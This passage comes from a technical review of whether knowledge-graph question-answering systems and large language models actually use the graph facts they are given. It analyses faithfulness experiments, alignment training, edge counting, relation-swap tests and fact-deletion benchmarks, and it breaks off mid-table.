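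No one rated the other paths in the same subgraphs either, so a low score could mean that attention highlighted a poor path or that ConceptNet had nothing better. A lack of better paths seems unlikely to fully explain low scores on CommonsenseQA, where the retrieved paths usually cover the necessary knowledge, according to the expert consulted for *CommonsenseVIS*.

### Which facts people think are needed

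A stricter comparison is to have people build explanations and then check whether models use the same facts. Aglionby did this for school science questions in the doctoral thesis *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering*. To make the comparison possible, Aglionby translated the facts in WorldTree into a graph of 14,000 edges with simpler and less ambiguous concepts, which produced explanations for 1,778 questions. Annotators then decided which facts were necessary, but their agreement was also modest, with a kappa of 0.34.

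Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about how much an explanation should include. To explain why a child sits at a desk in a schoolroom, one person might list only the fact that schoolrooms contain desks. Another might add that children go to school and that sitting requires furniture. Rycolab's *Collecting Knowledge Graph Explanations for Commonsense QA via Counterfactual Annotation*, an announcement of a 2022 talk by Aglionby, describes a way to deal with this. Annotators also explain an imagined situation that differs from the real one, and the researcher compares the two explanations. Facts that appear in both, such as what sitting requires, don't help choose between the answers. The thesis likewise aims for minimal, focused explanations, which psychological research suggests people prefer.

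Aglionby compared the human explanations with faithful explanations from two models and found an average normalised graph edit distance of 0.81. Graph edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one graph into another, such as adding or deleting an edge. There are several ways to normalise it, and a simple one counts only edge changes and divides by the total number of edges in the two graphs. If two explanations had five edges each and shared one, turning one into the other would take four deletions and four additions, giving 8/10 = 0.8. On that scale, 0.81 would mean that the model and the annotators shared roughly one fact in five.

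The thesis concludes that models use different facts from those people use. Its evidence is better than the user study's because it starts from explanations chosen for their faithfulness. But annotators whose agreement is 0.34 would also produce explanations that differ from each other, so the distance of 0.81 has to be compared with the distance between two people's explanations. The faithful explanations also probably required modified models, since the thesis found the existing ones highly unfaithful. Such modifications greatly lowered accuracy in the experiments described below, and a model that often answers wrongly is less likely to use the right facts.

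### Is attention an explanation?

Whether attention weights explain a prediction has been in dispute since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied text models in which attention sets how much each word contributes. The weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much removing the word changes the output. For many predictions, they also found a very different set of weights that led to almost the same output. They argued that if two very different sets of weights produce the same answer, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

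Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each example and left the rest of the trained model unchanged, so no model had learned to produce those weights. On some of the tasks, giving every word equal weight worked about as well as learned attention, so those tasks couldn't show much about cases where attention matters. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. A simpler network performed worse with the weights from these models than with the original ones. They concluded that attention can provide *an* explanation even if it isn't the only possible one, and that whether it counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for.

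The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither supports assuming that the item with the largest attention weight caused the answer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter recommend testing whether attention matters in the model at hand. Attention in graph modules may be a poor guide to what caused the answer. Wang and colleagues removed most of the parameters that set QA-GNN's attention without lowering its accuracy, so attention may have been one of its less important parts. The weights at each node in QA-GNN also sum to one, so a link can have a large weight just because the node has few other links.

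In MHGRN, the concept in the middle of a two-edge path affects neither the path's weight nor its message. Suppose that *child* leads to *schoolroom* through *classroom* and also through *building*, each time by an AtLocation edge and then a RelatedTo edge. Within one step of message passing, MHGRN gives both paths the same weight and message. If a display highlights the first path, a reader may think that classrooms mattered, but it mattered only that some concept linked *child* to *schoolroom* by those two types of edge.

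Aglionby and Teufel recommend extraction methods designed for faithfulness, such as GraphMask, which learns which edges can be dropped without changing the prediction. *SalKG* also labelled facts by their effect on the model's output. These methods could correct the choice of path, but they still cover only the graph module.

### Why a path cannot be the whole explanation

Aglionby and Teufel's main argument would apply even if attention identified the important edges perfectly. It has four premises:

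1. The explanation consists only of edges from the subgraph.
2. A highly faithful explanation has to contain all the facts that the model used to choose its answer.
3. The final classifier receives the text encoder's vector as well as the graph module's.
4. The text encoder can answer many of the questions alone, so it almost certainly contributes knowledge of its own.

The highlighted edges therefore leave out some of what led to the answer. This argument applies to every system that combines the two vectors in this way, however its graph module works.

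The first and third premises describe the systems. The fourth has strong empirical support, since RoBERTa-large answers most CommonsenseQA questions correctly without a graph. A designer could object to the second premise, because a path might faithfully describe what the graph contributed even if the text contributed more. That could be what a developer wants to know about a question that the model answers correctly only with the graph.

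This defence supports a weaker kind of explanation, which would have to specify how much the graph contributed to the particular answer and make clear that the path accounts for that part alone. The designers instead presented the path as evidence for the prediction. Aglionby and Teufel treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so they too can accept that some paths explain part of an answer, and they try to measure how large that part is.

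### Limiting the text encoder

Their measure assumes that if the graph module does most of the reasoning, large changes to its input should have a large effect on what the model does. So they shuffled the subgraphs across questions and retrained the model, as described earlier, then checked how close its accuracy came to random guessing. They took accuracy closer to random guessing as a sign that the module's explanations were more faithful.

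They then made two changes to the architecture. First, they stopped passing the text vector directly to the final classifier, though the text still influenced the graph module, which needs information about the question. Second, they also froze the text encoder, so training could not adapt it to the task. Without training on the task, RoBERTa-large's vectors gave accuracy only just above chance. The table shows average test accuracy over ten runs, all with RoBERTa-large.

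| Model | CommonsenseQA, right subgraphs | CommonsenseQA, shuffled | OpenBookQA, right subgraphs | OpenBookQA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 70.3 | 69.7 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| QA-GNN, no text vector in classifier | 64.7 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| QA-GNN, text encoder also frozen | 30.5 | 19.5 | 40.7 | 25.3 |
| MHGRN | 69.7 | 69.1 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| MHGRN, no text vector in classifier | 24.7 | 19.6 | 42.6 | 32.0 |
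| MHGRN, text encoder also frozen | 24.5 | 19.8 | 41.0 | 36.0 |

The original models' scores did not differ statistically significantly between the right and shuffled subgraphs. QA-GNN scored slightly higher on OpenBookQA with the shuffled subgraphs.

Without the text vector in its classifier, QA-GNN still answered 60.7% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly when given irrelevant subgraphs. The information must have come from the text, which enters QA-GNN's graph module as a node and reaches the classifier that way. A vector from the graph module can therefore contain a great deal of information that didn't come from the graph. In MHGRN, where the text affects only attention weights, accuracy with shuffled subgraphs fell to about chance on the same dataset after the text vector was removed.

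Freezing the encoder removed most of QA-GNN's remaining ability to answer without the right subgraph. With both changes, its accuracy with shuffled subgraphs was at chance on both benchmarks. But its accuracy with the right subgraphs also fell, by about 40 points on CommonsenseQA and 22 on OpenBookQA. Aglionby and Teufel accept this loss as an open problem and argue that being able to produce faithful explanations is valuable in itself.

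Their measure has a weakness at this end of the scale. A model that had learned nothing would also score at chance with shuffled subgraphs, and so would count as perfectly faithful. Comparing the loss with how far the model was above chance to begin with avoids this:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{accuracy with right subgraphs}-\text{accuracy with shuffled subgraphs}}{\text{accuracy with right subgraphs}-\text{chance}}$$

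Chance accuracy is 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five choices, and 25% on OpenBookQA, although Aglionby and Teufel give 25% for both. For the original QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA, the share of above-chance accuracy is about 1%. It rises to 9% after the first change and 100% after the second. For MHGRN on OpenBookQA, the share is about 1% at first, 60% after the first change and 31% after the second.

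The last of these drops is probably noise. MHGRN's accuracy with shuffled subgraphs rose from 32.0% to 36.0% when the encoder was frozen, and Aglionby and Teufel suggest that freezing removed a harmful training signal. But the standard deviations across runs were 13 and 10 points, so chance alone could explain a 4-point difference between averages.

With its text vector removed, MHGRN scored 24.7% on CommonsenseQA even with the right subgraphs, compared with 20% for chance. Aglionby and Teufel call this near chance. Since MHGRN did better on OpenBookQA, they think it more likely that the subgraphs lack useful information than that MHGRN couldn't learn to use them. The score is also very close to 25%, which is what you would expect from eliminating one of the five choices and guessing among the rest. The match could be a coincidence, but it fits the earlier suggestion that ConceptNet helps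 rule out the choice that a worker made up.

The results show that the text encoder can supply nearly all of the accuracy, so a path shown beside the answer could account for at most a small part of it. They don't prove that the original trained models ignored their subgraphs, because the experiment used new models.

### Training the graph module to agree with the full model

Aglionby and Teufel increased faithfulness by weakening the text encoder. Zhai, Zubiaga and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, tried to keep accuracy by training the graph module to give the same answers as the whole system. They developed this from the agreement test Zhai and Zubiaga proposed in an earlier version of the paper.

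The test compares the full model M with the same model after someone has masked the text encoder's output, written M∖z. If ŷ is the choice that a model ranks first, then agreement over N questions is

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i(M)=\hat y_i(M_{\setminus z})\big]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Zhai and colleagues call this LM-KG Fidelity. It doesn't matter whether the shared answer is right.

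Agreement is no use as a training target because it jumps from 0 to 1 as the answer changes. Zhai and colleagues therefore use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' probabilities. If P is the full model's distribution over the answer choices, Q is the masked model's and A is the average of the two, then

$$J(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,A)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,A)$$

KL measures the distance between two distributions, and RL-RR also used it in its reward. J is zero if P and Q are identical and at most about 0.69.

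The full and masked models can give different answers even when the divergence J is low, and the same answer when it is high. Suppose the full model gives "schoolroom", "library" and "office building" probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the masked model gives 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. Their answers differ, but J is only 0.002. If the full model instead gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and the masked model gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, both answer "schoolroom", but J is about 0.15. When the full model is confident, low divergence is a stricter requirement than agreement, because the masked model has to be as confident as the full one.

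Training minimises the usual loss for wrong answers together with the divergence. In outline,

$$L = L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda\,J(P,Q)$$

where λ sets how much the divergence counts. The method, called LKDA, changes the full model as well as the graph module, because the two versions share their parameters.

The table below shows agreement on the test questions before and after this training. GreaseLM, the third system, passes information between text and graph throughout its processing.

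| Model | CommonsenseQA, before | CommonsenseQA, after | OpenBookQA, before | OpenBookQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 39.8 | 98.7 | 45.5 | 98.0 |
| GreaseLM | 40.7 | 98.0 | 62.7 | 99.6 |
| MHGRN | 51.0 | 95.0 | 73.0 | 97.4 |

(The text of the paper gives 75.7% as QA-GNN's starting point on CommonsenseQA. Its stated gain of 58.9 points matches the 39.8% in the table, and the higher figure seems to be left over from the earlier version.)

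Before alignment, the graph module often gave a different answer from the full model when the text vector was masked. Masking also reduced accuracy sharply, by 39.7 points for GreaseLM on the CommonsenseQA development set. Some of this would have happened even if the graph module were important, because the models had never been trained without the text vector. After alignment, masking made little difference to accuracy, as intended.

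Zhai and colleagues also compare their method with freezing the text encoder, and list agreement of only 24.5% to 45.6% for the frozen models. These figures are probably accuracies, since six of the eight match, after rounding, those that Aglionby and Teufel reported for the same models. A frozen model could be wrong most of the time and still agree closely with its graph module, so the comparison gives no reason to think that alignment is more faithful.

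### The jump on OpenBookQA

Alignment also appeared to make the models much more accurate. Zhai and Zubiaga report that QA-GNN's accuracy on the OpenBookQA test rose from 70.4% to 80.0%, and GreaseLM's from 71.6% to 82.4%. QA-GNN's gain is 48 questions out of 500, about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference between two independent scores, which is too large to attribute to a lucky set of questions.

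It is also hard to explain by alignment. The extra term in the loss only penalizes disagreement between two versions of a model, and adds no new facts or information about which answers are right. This constraint might reduce overfitting, but QA-GNN's entire gain from having a graph was 3 points on this benchmark in the corrected comparison with the same encoder.

A difference in encoder or input would easily explain the gap between the aligned and unaligned models' scores. AristoRoBERTa, which also receives science facts as text, scores about 78% without a graph and 83% with QA-GNN, compared with 65% and 68% for plain RoBERTa-large. The aligned models' scores are thus typical of systems that receive the science facts, while the unaligned models' scores are closer to those of systems that don't. The paper compares aligned GreaseLM with a fine-tuned T5, a larger text model whose score of 83.2%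 Yasunaga and colleagues list among systems that received the facts.

As described, though, the conditions were equal. Zhai and colleagues name RoBERTa-large as the encoder for all the models "for fair comparison", and they describe the input as the question joined to the answer choice. If that is accurate for every run, a different input cannot be the reason. The starting score of 70.4% raises a smaller doubt, because it is close to the 70.5% that QA-GNN's designers first published, before they corrected the choice of checkpoints. Aglionby and Teufel got 63.0% when they trained the same model ten times.

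Running RoBERTa-large alone in the same code, with the same inputs and the same rule for choosing checkpoints, would show whether the starting point is comparable. Until someone does that, the ten-point gain is weak evidence that better alignment lets a model get more from its graph.

### Does imitation make the graph module a cause?

An aligned module gives the same answer as the full model, but the causes of that answer may differ. Zhai and colleagues say they want to prevent such spurious explanations, yet their training objective measures only the answers.

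In a simple case, perfect alignment between the full and masked models' probabilities would make the graph module the cause of the answer. Suppose the classifier is linear, with score w·t + u·g for text vector t and graph vector g, and masking replaces t with zeros, leaving a score of u·g. The two models' probabilities can be identical only if w·t is the same for every answer choice. The text vector then has no effect on the answer, and any difference between the choices comes from the graph vector.

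The real classifiers are small neural networks, which allow other solutions. A network could learn to take the larger of a text score and a graph score. If the two scores were always equal, masking either the text or the graph alone would change nothing. The answer would have two sufficient causes, and a path from the graph would describe only one of them. Replacing the graph vector while keeping the text vector would reveal such a case, since the answer would stay the same.

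A larger problem is that the graph *module* can cause an answer even when the graph's *facts* do not. For example, QA-GNN scored 60.7% with irrelevant subgraphs and no text vector in its classifier. Zhai and colleagues mask the text more thoroughly than that experiment, but they write that the node features in training come from passing the question and answer choice through RoBERTa-large. If so, the nodes may still contain the text after masking.

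The scores make it likely that the graph module learned during alignment to do the text encoder's work, using information from the text. Aligned QA-GNN answers 80.0% of OpenBookQA questions correctly and gives the same answer as its masked version on 98.0%, so the masked version must be right on at least 78%. That is 13 points above RoBERTa-large with no graph and almost twice what QA-GNN achieved when Aglionby and Teufel froze its text encoder. ConceptNet alone is unlikely to supply this much knowledge, because other graph models lost little accuracy on this benchmark when their edges were removed.

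Zhai and colleagues tested whether the aligned module depends on the items it highlights by removing node features, starting with those given the highest attention weights. Removing a tenth of the features barely changed the original QA-GNN's accuracy but lowered the aligned version's by around 10 points. When they removed features from the aligned models at random instead, accuracy fell more slowly.

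That last comparison is the most useful because both kinds of removal produce unfamiliar input. The faster drop suggests that attention in the aligned models does identify the more important nodes. But the experiment removed node features. If those features contain the question's text, removing them takes away text along with the concepts, and the result doesn't show that any *fact* about those concepts mattered.

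The earlier version removed edges instead, which is closer to a test of facts. Zhai and Zubiaga report that removing the top 1% of edges barely changed the original QA-GNN's score but lowered the aligned model's by 25 to 30 points. The aligned model therefore needed those edges, but it may have needed them as facts or as links that carried information from the text to the classifier. Giving those edges wrong relation types, or replacing the subgraph with one from another question while keeping the text features, would help distinguish these explanations.

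### The exact explanation of an edge counter

The Graph Soft Counter avoids most of these difficulties because it only adds up learned values for edges. In the earlier worked example, "schoolroom" had a graph score 0.5 higher than "library", entirely because of one extra AtLocation fact. Identifying that fact doesn't require interpreting attention weights or using a separate model to estimate which edges were important.

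The counter also shows when the graph determined the answer, because the system adds the graph score to the text score. Suppose the text scores are 1.2 for "schoolroom" and 1.5 for "library". The graph score is 0.5 higher for "schoolroom", so its total is 0.2 higher and the system chooses it. Without the extra AtLocation fact, the system would have chosen "library". The counter doesn't show why the text encoder scored "library" higher, so Aglionby and Teufel's argument still applies to the text score.

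The counter cannot provide the kind of explanation that the designers of graph modules had in mind. The faithful explanation is that "schoolroom" had one more AtLocation edge from a question concept than "library" had. The counter does not use chains such as *child* to *classroom* to *schoolroom*. The extra edge was (child, AtLocation, schoolroom), but the senseless (sit, AtLocation, schoolroom) would have given the same graph score. Highlighting the extra edge could therefore wrongly suggest that the system had considered where children are found.

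## Do large language models use graph facts placed in their input?

Many newer question-answering systems have no trained graph module of the kind described so far. They retrieve facts from a knowledge graph and add them to the input of a large language model such as GPT-4o, usually as text. The model then processes a fact such as (child, AtLocation, classroom) in the same way as the question. Other systems add graph tokens instead of text. A small graph network encodes each node as a vector, and a learned projection converts the vector to the format the language model uses for words.

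This changes which shortcuts are possible. An edge counter can't distinguish a classroom from a whale, but a language model learned what both words mean in pretraining, so it can use the content of a fact. It could also ignore the relation and pick the most suitable name from the retrieved facts, or ignore the facts and answer from memory. The last possibility is the text-only hypothesis, which is more plausible here than it was for RoBERTa because large models store many more facts.

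Reading facts as text can work much better than passing them through a graph network. In *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026) compared the two methods on FactKG, a set of 108,675 claims to check against DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia. BERT scored 92.7% when it read each claim followed by the triples as text. A version of the graph network QA-GNN built on the same BERT scored 69.6%. Upadhyay et al. suggest that BERT can compare each word of the claim with each word of the evidence, while the graph network loses this detail when it pools its nodes.

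The choice of facts made some difference too. In a smaller experiment, BERT received ten triples per claim. It scored 73.5% when the triples were picked at random from the claim's subgraph and 78.9% when GPT-4.1-mini chose them for relevance. The random triples still concerned entities in the claim, so this is a smaller change than giving the model facts about other entities.

### Counting the links between two nodes

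In August 2026, Guo and colleagues published HopQA, the shortest-route task described earlier. A language model reads graph tokens and gives the number of links on the shortest route between two named nodes. Each of four graphs has 2,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, with the five possible answers equally common. Guo and colleagues trained only one language model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, from 2024.

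Their system, S²GE, first selects up to 32 nodes around the two named ones. It sorts them so that the named nodes come first, followed by nodes close to them, and marks each node's role. A one-layer graph network then mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours, and a projection turns the results into tokens. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + 0.25\,\big\lVert \hat Z \hat Z^{\top} - \hat A \big\rVert^2$$

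where Ẑ holds the tokens, each scaled to length one, and Â records which selected nodes have links. The second term encourages the tokens of linked nodes to be similar. It seems to matter little, since removing it left accuracy on one of the graphs, PubMed, at 52.0%.

The table compares scores with the normal graph tokens to scores with no graph tokens and with the same tokens in shuffled order. Each graph's scores come from a single training run.

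| Graph | Readable order | No graph | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP (publications) | 34.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| Biomedical | 57.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GoodReads (books) | 76.6 | 9.8 | 34.2 |
| PubMed (citations) | 52.0 | 19.5 | 51.3 |

Shuffling here changes the input much less than in the ConceptNet experiments. It reorders the tokens but keeps their content, including each token's information about its node's neighbours. A model that stays accurate after shuffling could therefore still be using the right graph.

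On PubMed, the model seems to need the graph tokens but hardly needs their order. Without the graph, it does no better than guessing. On GoodReads, order matters too, since shuffling the tokens removes most of the gain, but shuffled tokens are still far better than none.

On DBLP, the model does worse with shuffled tokens than with none, but it may not need much of the information in their order. In a separate experiment, models with random ordering averaged 33.8%, against 36.5% for the full system. If Guo and colleagues trained those models with the random order, the low score of 6.0% mostly shows that a model trained on one order fails on another.

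On the Biomedical graph, the model does almost as well without the tokens, scoring 57%. The five answers are equally common, so always giving the same one would score only 20%, and the model must be getting information from the text of the question. It may have learned during training on HopQA that certain kinds of node, such as a drug and a disease, tend to be a certain distance apart. This knowledge would be in the model's weights, but it wouldn't come from pretraining. A graph network without a language model scored only 27.8% on this graph.

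Even where the model needs the tokens, it may not follow the links from node to node. When Guo and colleagues removed information about how many links each node has, accuracy on DBLP fell from 36.5% to 22.8%, so the model relied partly on link counts. S²GE's sorting step also measures distances among the selected nodes, so S²GE processes part of the graph's structure before the language model receives any input. Removing the cues about distance and number of links lowered performance by 6.1 points on PubMed, and choosing nodes without regard to the question lowered it by 27 points.

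Guo and colleagues also report that two earlier systems, G-Retriever and LLaGA, score almost zero. This is weak evidence that those systems can't use a graph. The scoring accepts only a single number, so it counts "The shortest hop count is 3" as wrong even when the answer is three. When Guo and colleagues instead took the first number in each response, G-Retriever scored 45.8% on the Biomedical graph. They also trained S²GE on HopQA but used the released versions of the two earlier systems.

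### Relations or only names?

A model that reads triples as text could use the names in them and ignore the relation. In *Do LLMs actually use relations in a KG?*, Okonkwo and Arpinar (2026) tested this in conversations about films, books, sports and other topics. They gave each model a fact such as (Iron Man, starred_actor, Robert Downey Jr.) and asked it to continue the conversation. They then replaced the relation with a wrong one, such as written_by, or listed only the two names.

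They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and two of Qwen2.5 (7B and 32B), all from 2024. The conversations came from two datasets, with 3,216 and 778 turns. They measured how far the response changed with ROUGE-L, which is 1 when two texts have the same words in the same order and 0 when they share none, and calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1-\text{ROUGE-L}(\text{right relation},\ \text{wrong relation})}{1-\text{ROUGE-L}(\text{right relation},\ \text{names only})}$$

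The ratio was between 0.82 and 0.98 for every model on both datasets. Okonkwo and Arpinar conclude that models mostly use the names, because a wrong relation changes the response almost as much as having no relation.

The ratio doesn't support this conclusion. A model that ignored relations completely would give the same response with the right relation and the wrong one, so the numerator, and therefore the ratio, would be zero. A model that followed every relation would change its response when the relation was wrong, which would make the ratio high. A high ratio is therefore at least as consistent with using the relation as with ignoring it. To tell which the model is doing, we need to know how large the changes were and how much two responses to the same prompt would differ.

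Human ratings also suggest that relations matter. Three raters compared GPT-4o's responses on 100 turns without knowing which relation it had received. They preferred the response based on the right relation on 53% of turns and the one based on the wrong relation on 8%. On 58% of turns, they couldn't tell which response came from the wrong relation. This figure was 95% for turns where the two responses were identical, since raters could pick the right one only by luck.

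Individual responses show models both ignoring and using relation labels. For the novel *Blood Promise*, one model gave an identical reply whether the graph linked the book to young-adult fiction by has_genre or starred_actors. Ignoring the label is sensible there, because a genre can't be an actor. For the film *The Apostle*, changing written_by to "sport played" led a model to mention baseball-related roles that Robert Duvall had played. Okonkwo and Arpinar describe this as confusion caused by the label's wording, but the mistake also shows that the model used the label.

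They also say that larger models depend less on relations, because on one dataset the ratio rose from 0.821 for the smaller Llama model to 0.959 for the larger one. But if a high ratio can mean that a model uses the relation, the larger model might depend on it more. The pattern also isn't consistent, since the larger Qwen model had a slightly lower ratio than the smaller one on the other dataset.

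### Random, shuffled and compressed graphs

In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) used a more open task. They asked Mistral-7B (2023), Llama-3.1-70B (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) to propose solutions to 100 problems in battery science. Each problem had a graph of 15 to 18 facts about what fails, what to change, why the change should work and what it should achieve.

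One condition replaced the graph with one from a different problem. Another kept the concepts but shuffled the relation labels among them. Each response received one score for the share of the graph's concepts that appeared in it and a separate score for relations. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Concepts: real graph minus random graph | Relations: real graph minus shuffled graph |
|---|---|---|
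| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.290 | 0.187 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.008 | −0.080 |

Sourav and colleagues conclude that Gemini uses the graph the most and that Mistral's use is weak and easily disrupted. They say that shuffling strongly degrades Mistral, but the difference is negative, so Mistral scored higher with the shuffled labels.

The relation score is a poor test of whether a model understood the facts. It measures whether a response contains words associated with each relation type in the graph, such as "because" for a mechanism or "improve" for an outcome. Shuffling the labels doesn't change which types are present, so a response could get a perfect score while attaching every relation to the wrong concept. Mistral scored 0.574 when it received relation types with the concepts hidden, almost as high as its 0.596 with the full graph. Gemini's lower score with shuffled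 labels still shows that the labels affected what it wrote.

The small difference for Mistral in the first column is also ambiguous. If the researchers scored each response against the graph that came with it, the difference would be small whether Mistral ignored both graphs or copied concepts equally from both.

An experiment by Sourav and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the models used the facts, because adding false facts changed the models' responses. False facts closely related to the problem changed the responses more than less relevant ones did.

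The paper's main claim is that a model often needs only part of the graph. Responses based on eight facts, about half of the graph, were similar in meaning to responses based on the whole graph. Eight random facts often worked about as well as eight chosen for relevance. This suggests that the facts overlap so much that removing many of them has little effect. In such a graph, stable output after some facts are removed isn't evidence that the model ignores the facts.

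The graphs also contain the proposed change and its mechanism, which make up most of the hypothesis the model has to produce. To check how much the models were repeating the expected result, Sourav and colleagues removed all facts about outcomes from the graphs. Gemini's relation score fell from 0.580 to 0.439, but the graphs still contained the change and mechanism.

A materials scientist rated responses to five problems without knowing which had used a graph. Responses based on the full graph scored 4.0 out of 5 for how specific their mechanisms were, compared with 2.4 for those without a graph. But the researchers had picked problems where the responses with the graph mentioned every concept in it and those without it mentioned none. The ratings therefore illustrate how responses differ when graph use differs greatly, but they don't measure how often that happens.

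### Graphs that contradict the model

Replacing the right answer in the graph with a false one makes it easier to tell where a model's response came from. A model that gives the false answer almost certainly got it from the graph, while one that gives the true answer probably relied on what it learned in training.

In a master's thesis in Milan, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro (2026) changed the answers in the graph for 1,462 questions from WebQSP, a set of factual questions that a graph can answer. Each answer was changed consistently throughout the graph. The new answers were slightly wrong, significantly wrong, comical, or hashes (meaningless strings of letters and digits).

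The thesis compares two methods of supplying facts to GPT-4.1-nano (2025), which gives the final answer. In Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), a separately trained language model proposes sequences of relations, and the system looks up matching paths. In Graph Constrained Reasoning (GCR), a trained model writes the paths itself but can produce only those in the graph. The table gives percentages of questions. The remaining answers were wrong in some other way.

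| Answer in the graph | GCR: same as graph | GCR: true answer instead | RoG: same as graph | RoG: true answer instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 87 | – | 80 | – |
| Slightly wrong | 64 | 10 | 50 | 21 |
| Significantly wrong | 52 | 11 | 39 | 20 |
| Comical | 63 | 10 | 42 | 25 |
| Hash | 24 | 21 | 7 | 35 |

GPT-4.1-nano used the graph on many questions. With GCR, it gave the false answer on more than half of the questions for every kind of change to the graph except the hash. These answers are much stronger evidence of graph use than a gain in accuracy, because neither memory nor better training could produce them. The test doesn't show whether the model understood the relations, though, since it could have copied the name at the end of a path.

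The model sometimes answered from memory instead of using the graph, most often when the graph's answer was a hash, a string of random characters. This may be reasonable, since a person who read that a politician's birthplace was a random string would suspect an error. A model that used every fact in its input would be easy to mislead, so how much it should rely on the graph depends on how trustworthy the graph is.

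Dell’Oro found that about 70% to 85% of the errors occurred when the final model had a suitable path and didn't follow it, so missing paths explain only a minority. The larger GPT-4.1 followed the graph about four percentage points more often than GPT-4.1-nano, but it answered only 86 questions.

### Missing facts

Deleting facts tests whether a model needs them, as long as it can't easily recover them from what remains. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues deleted facts from Freebase, a large general graph, and tested three systems in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (2025). RoG works as it did in the Milan thesis. In Think-on-Graph (ToG), a language model, here Llama 2 70B (2023), explores the graph step by step. G-Retriever gives the language model a small part of the graph, encoded as vectors. The table shows each system's accuracy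 on WebQSP, measured as the share of the right answers that appear in the response.

| Graph | RoG | ToG | G-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.8 | 44.2 | 53.4 |
| 20% of facts deleted at random | 72.2 | 41.6 | 50.9 |
| One fact deleted from a shortest path to the answer | 65.4 | 38.3 | 49.4 |
| No retrieval | 50.5 | 34.6 | 29.7 |

The small losses from random deletion are consistent with the systems using the graph. If each answer depended on one fact, deleting 20% of facts should remove about 20% of the gain from retrieval. RoG gained 26.3 points from retrieval, so it should have lost about 5.3 points, which is close to the 4.6 it did lose. ToG lost slightly more than 20% of its gain, and G-Retriever lost less.

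Deleting one fact from a path to the answer removed over 40% of RoG's gain, even though Freebase often has other paths to the answer. On a second, more complex set of questions, all three systems also lost accuracy under every kind of deletion. By contrast, deleting almost every edge had little effect on MHGRN's OpenBookQA results.

One question asked which country Justin Bieber was born in. After the researchers deleted his Canadian nationality from the graph, RoG answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario". The graph still contained a longer path to Canada through London, the city in Ontario where Bieber was born. The researchers see these answers as a failure to combine facts. The answers also suggest that the models relied on the graph, because the language models had probably learned in pretraining that Bieber is Canadian.

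The researchers acknowledge that these deletions sometimes leave no facts that imply the answer, so even a perfect reasoner would fail. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) addressed this with a benchmark called BRINK. They searched three graphs for rules, such as that a parent's other child is a sibling. They then deleted facts that a rule could recover and kept the facts the rule needs. They also replaced names with random numbers so the models couldn't answer from memory.

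All six systems tested became much worse at finding the deleted answers. They used Llama 2 models or GPT-3.5-turbo, both from 2023. Total accuracy can hide this problem, as it did for a seventh system, Generate-on-Graph. On a graph of family relationships, it found at least one right answer to 60% of questions before the deletions and 58% afterwards, but the share of those successes that included the deleted answer fell from 96% to 28%. Generate-on-Graph tries to fill gaps from the language model's memory, which doesn't help when the graph identifies people by numbers such as "139".

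The systems therefore used direct facts when they had them but often failed to infer missing ones. In about 70% of failures, the system had not retrieved a path that supported the answer. When the researchers supplied both the path and the rule, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 84% to 88% of questions correctly and GPT-4o (2024) answered 90% to 94%.

BRINK may be too harsh a test of the models because some of its rules are unreliable. A rule had to hold in only about 30% of the cases it applied to. One example requires inferring the currency of a film's budget from the country where the film was made and the currency used to measure New York's economy. A careful person might hesitate to draw that conclusion without being told the rule.

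Replacing the random numbers with real names made every system more accurate, which the researchers attribute to memorised knowledge. But names also help a system interpret a question and choose useful relations. Made-up names would separate these effects, since they look like names but models have no memorised facts about them. Sheikhi, Huang and Zaiane also hide names in *Improving LLM’s Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, to make models depend more on the supplied graph. They found that models often relied on their own knowledge even when retrieval was perfect.

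### Do models rely on the graph more when they lack the answer?

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested this idea most directly. Both work at Samyama, which makes the graph engine they used. They gave four models medical questions with and without facts from PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases and genes. The models were GPT-4o-mini (2024), GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1 (both April 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). To retrieve the facts used in the table, GPT-4.1 wrote a database query for each question, and the answering model received the results. The invented facts are about fictional drugs and diseases, so no model could have learned them.

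| Model | MedQA exam questions, no graph | MedQA, with graph | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100.0 |
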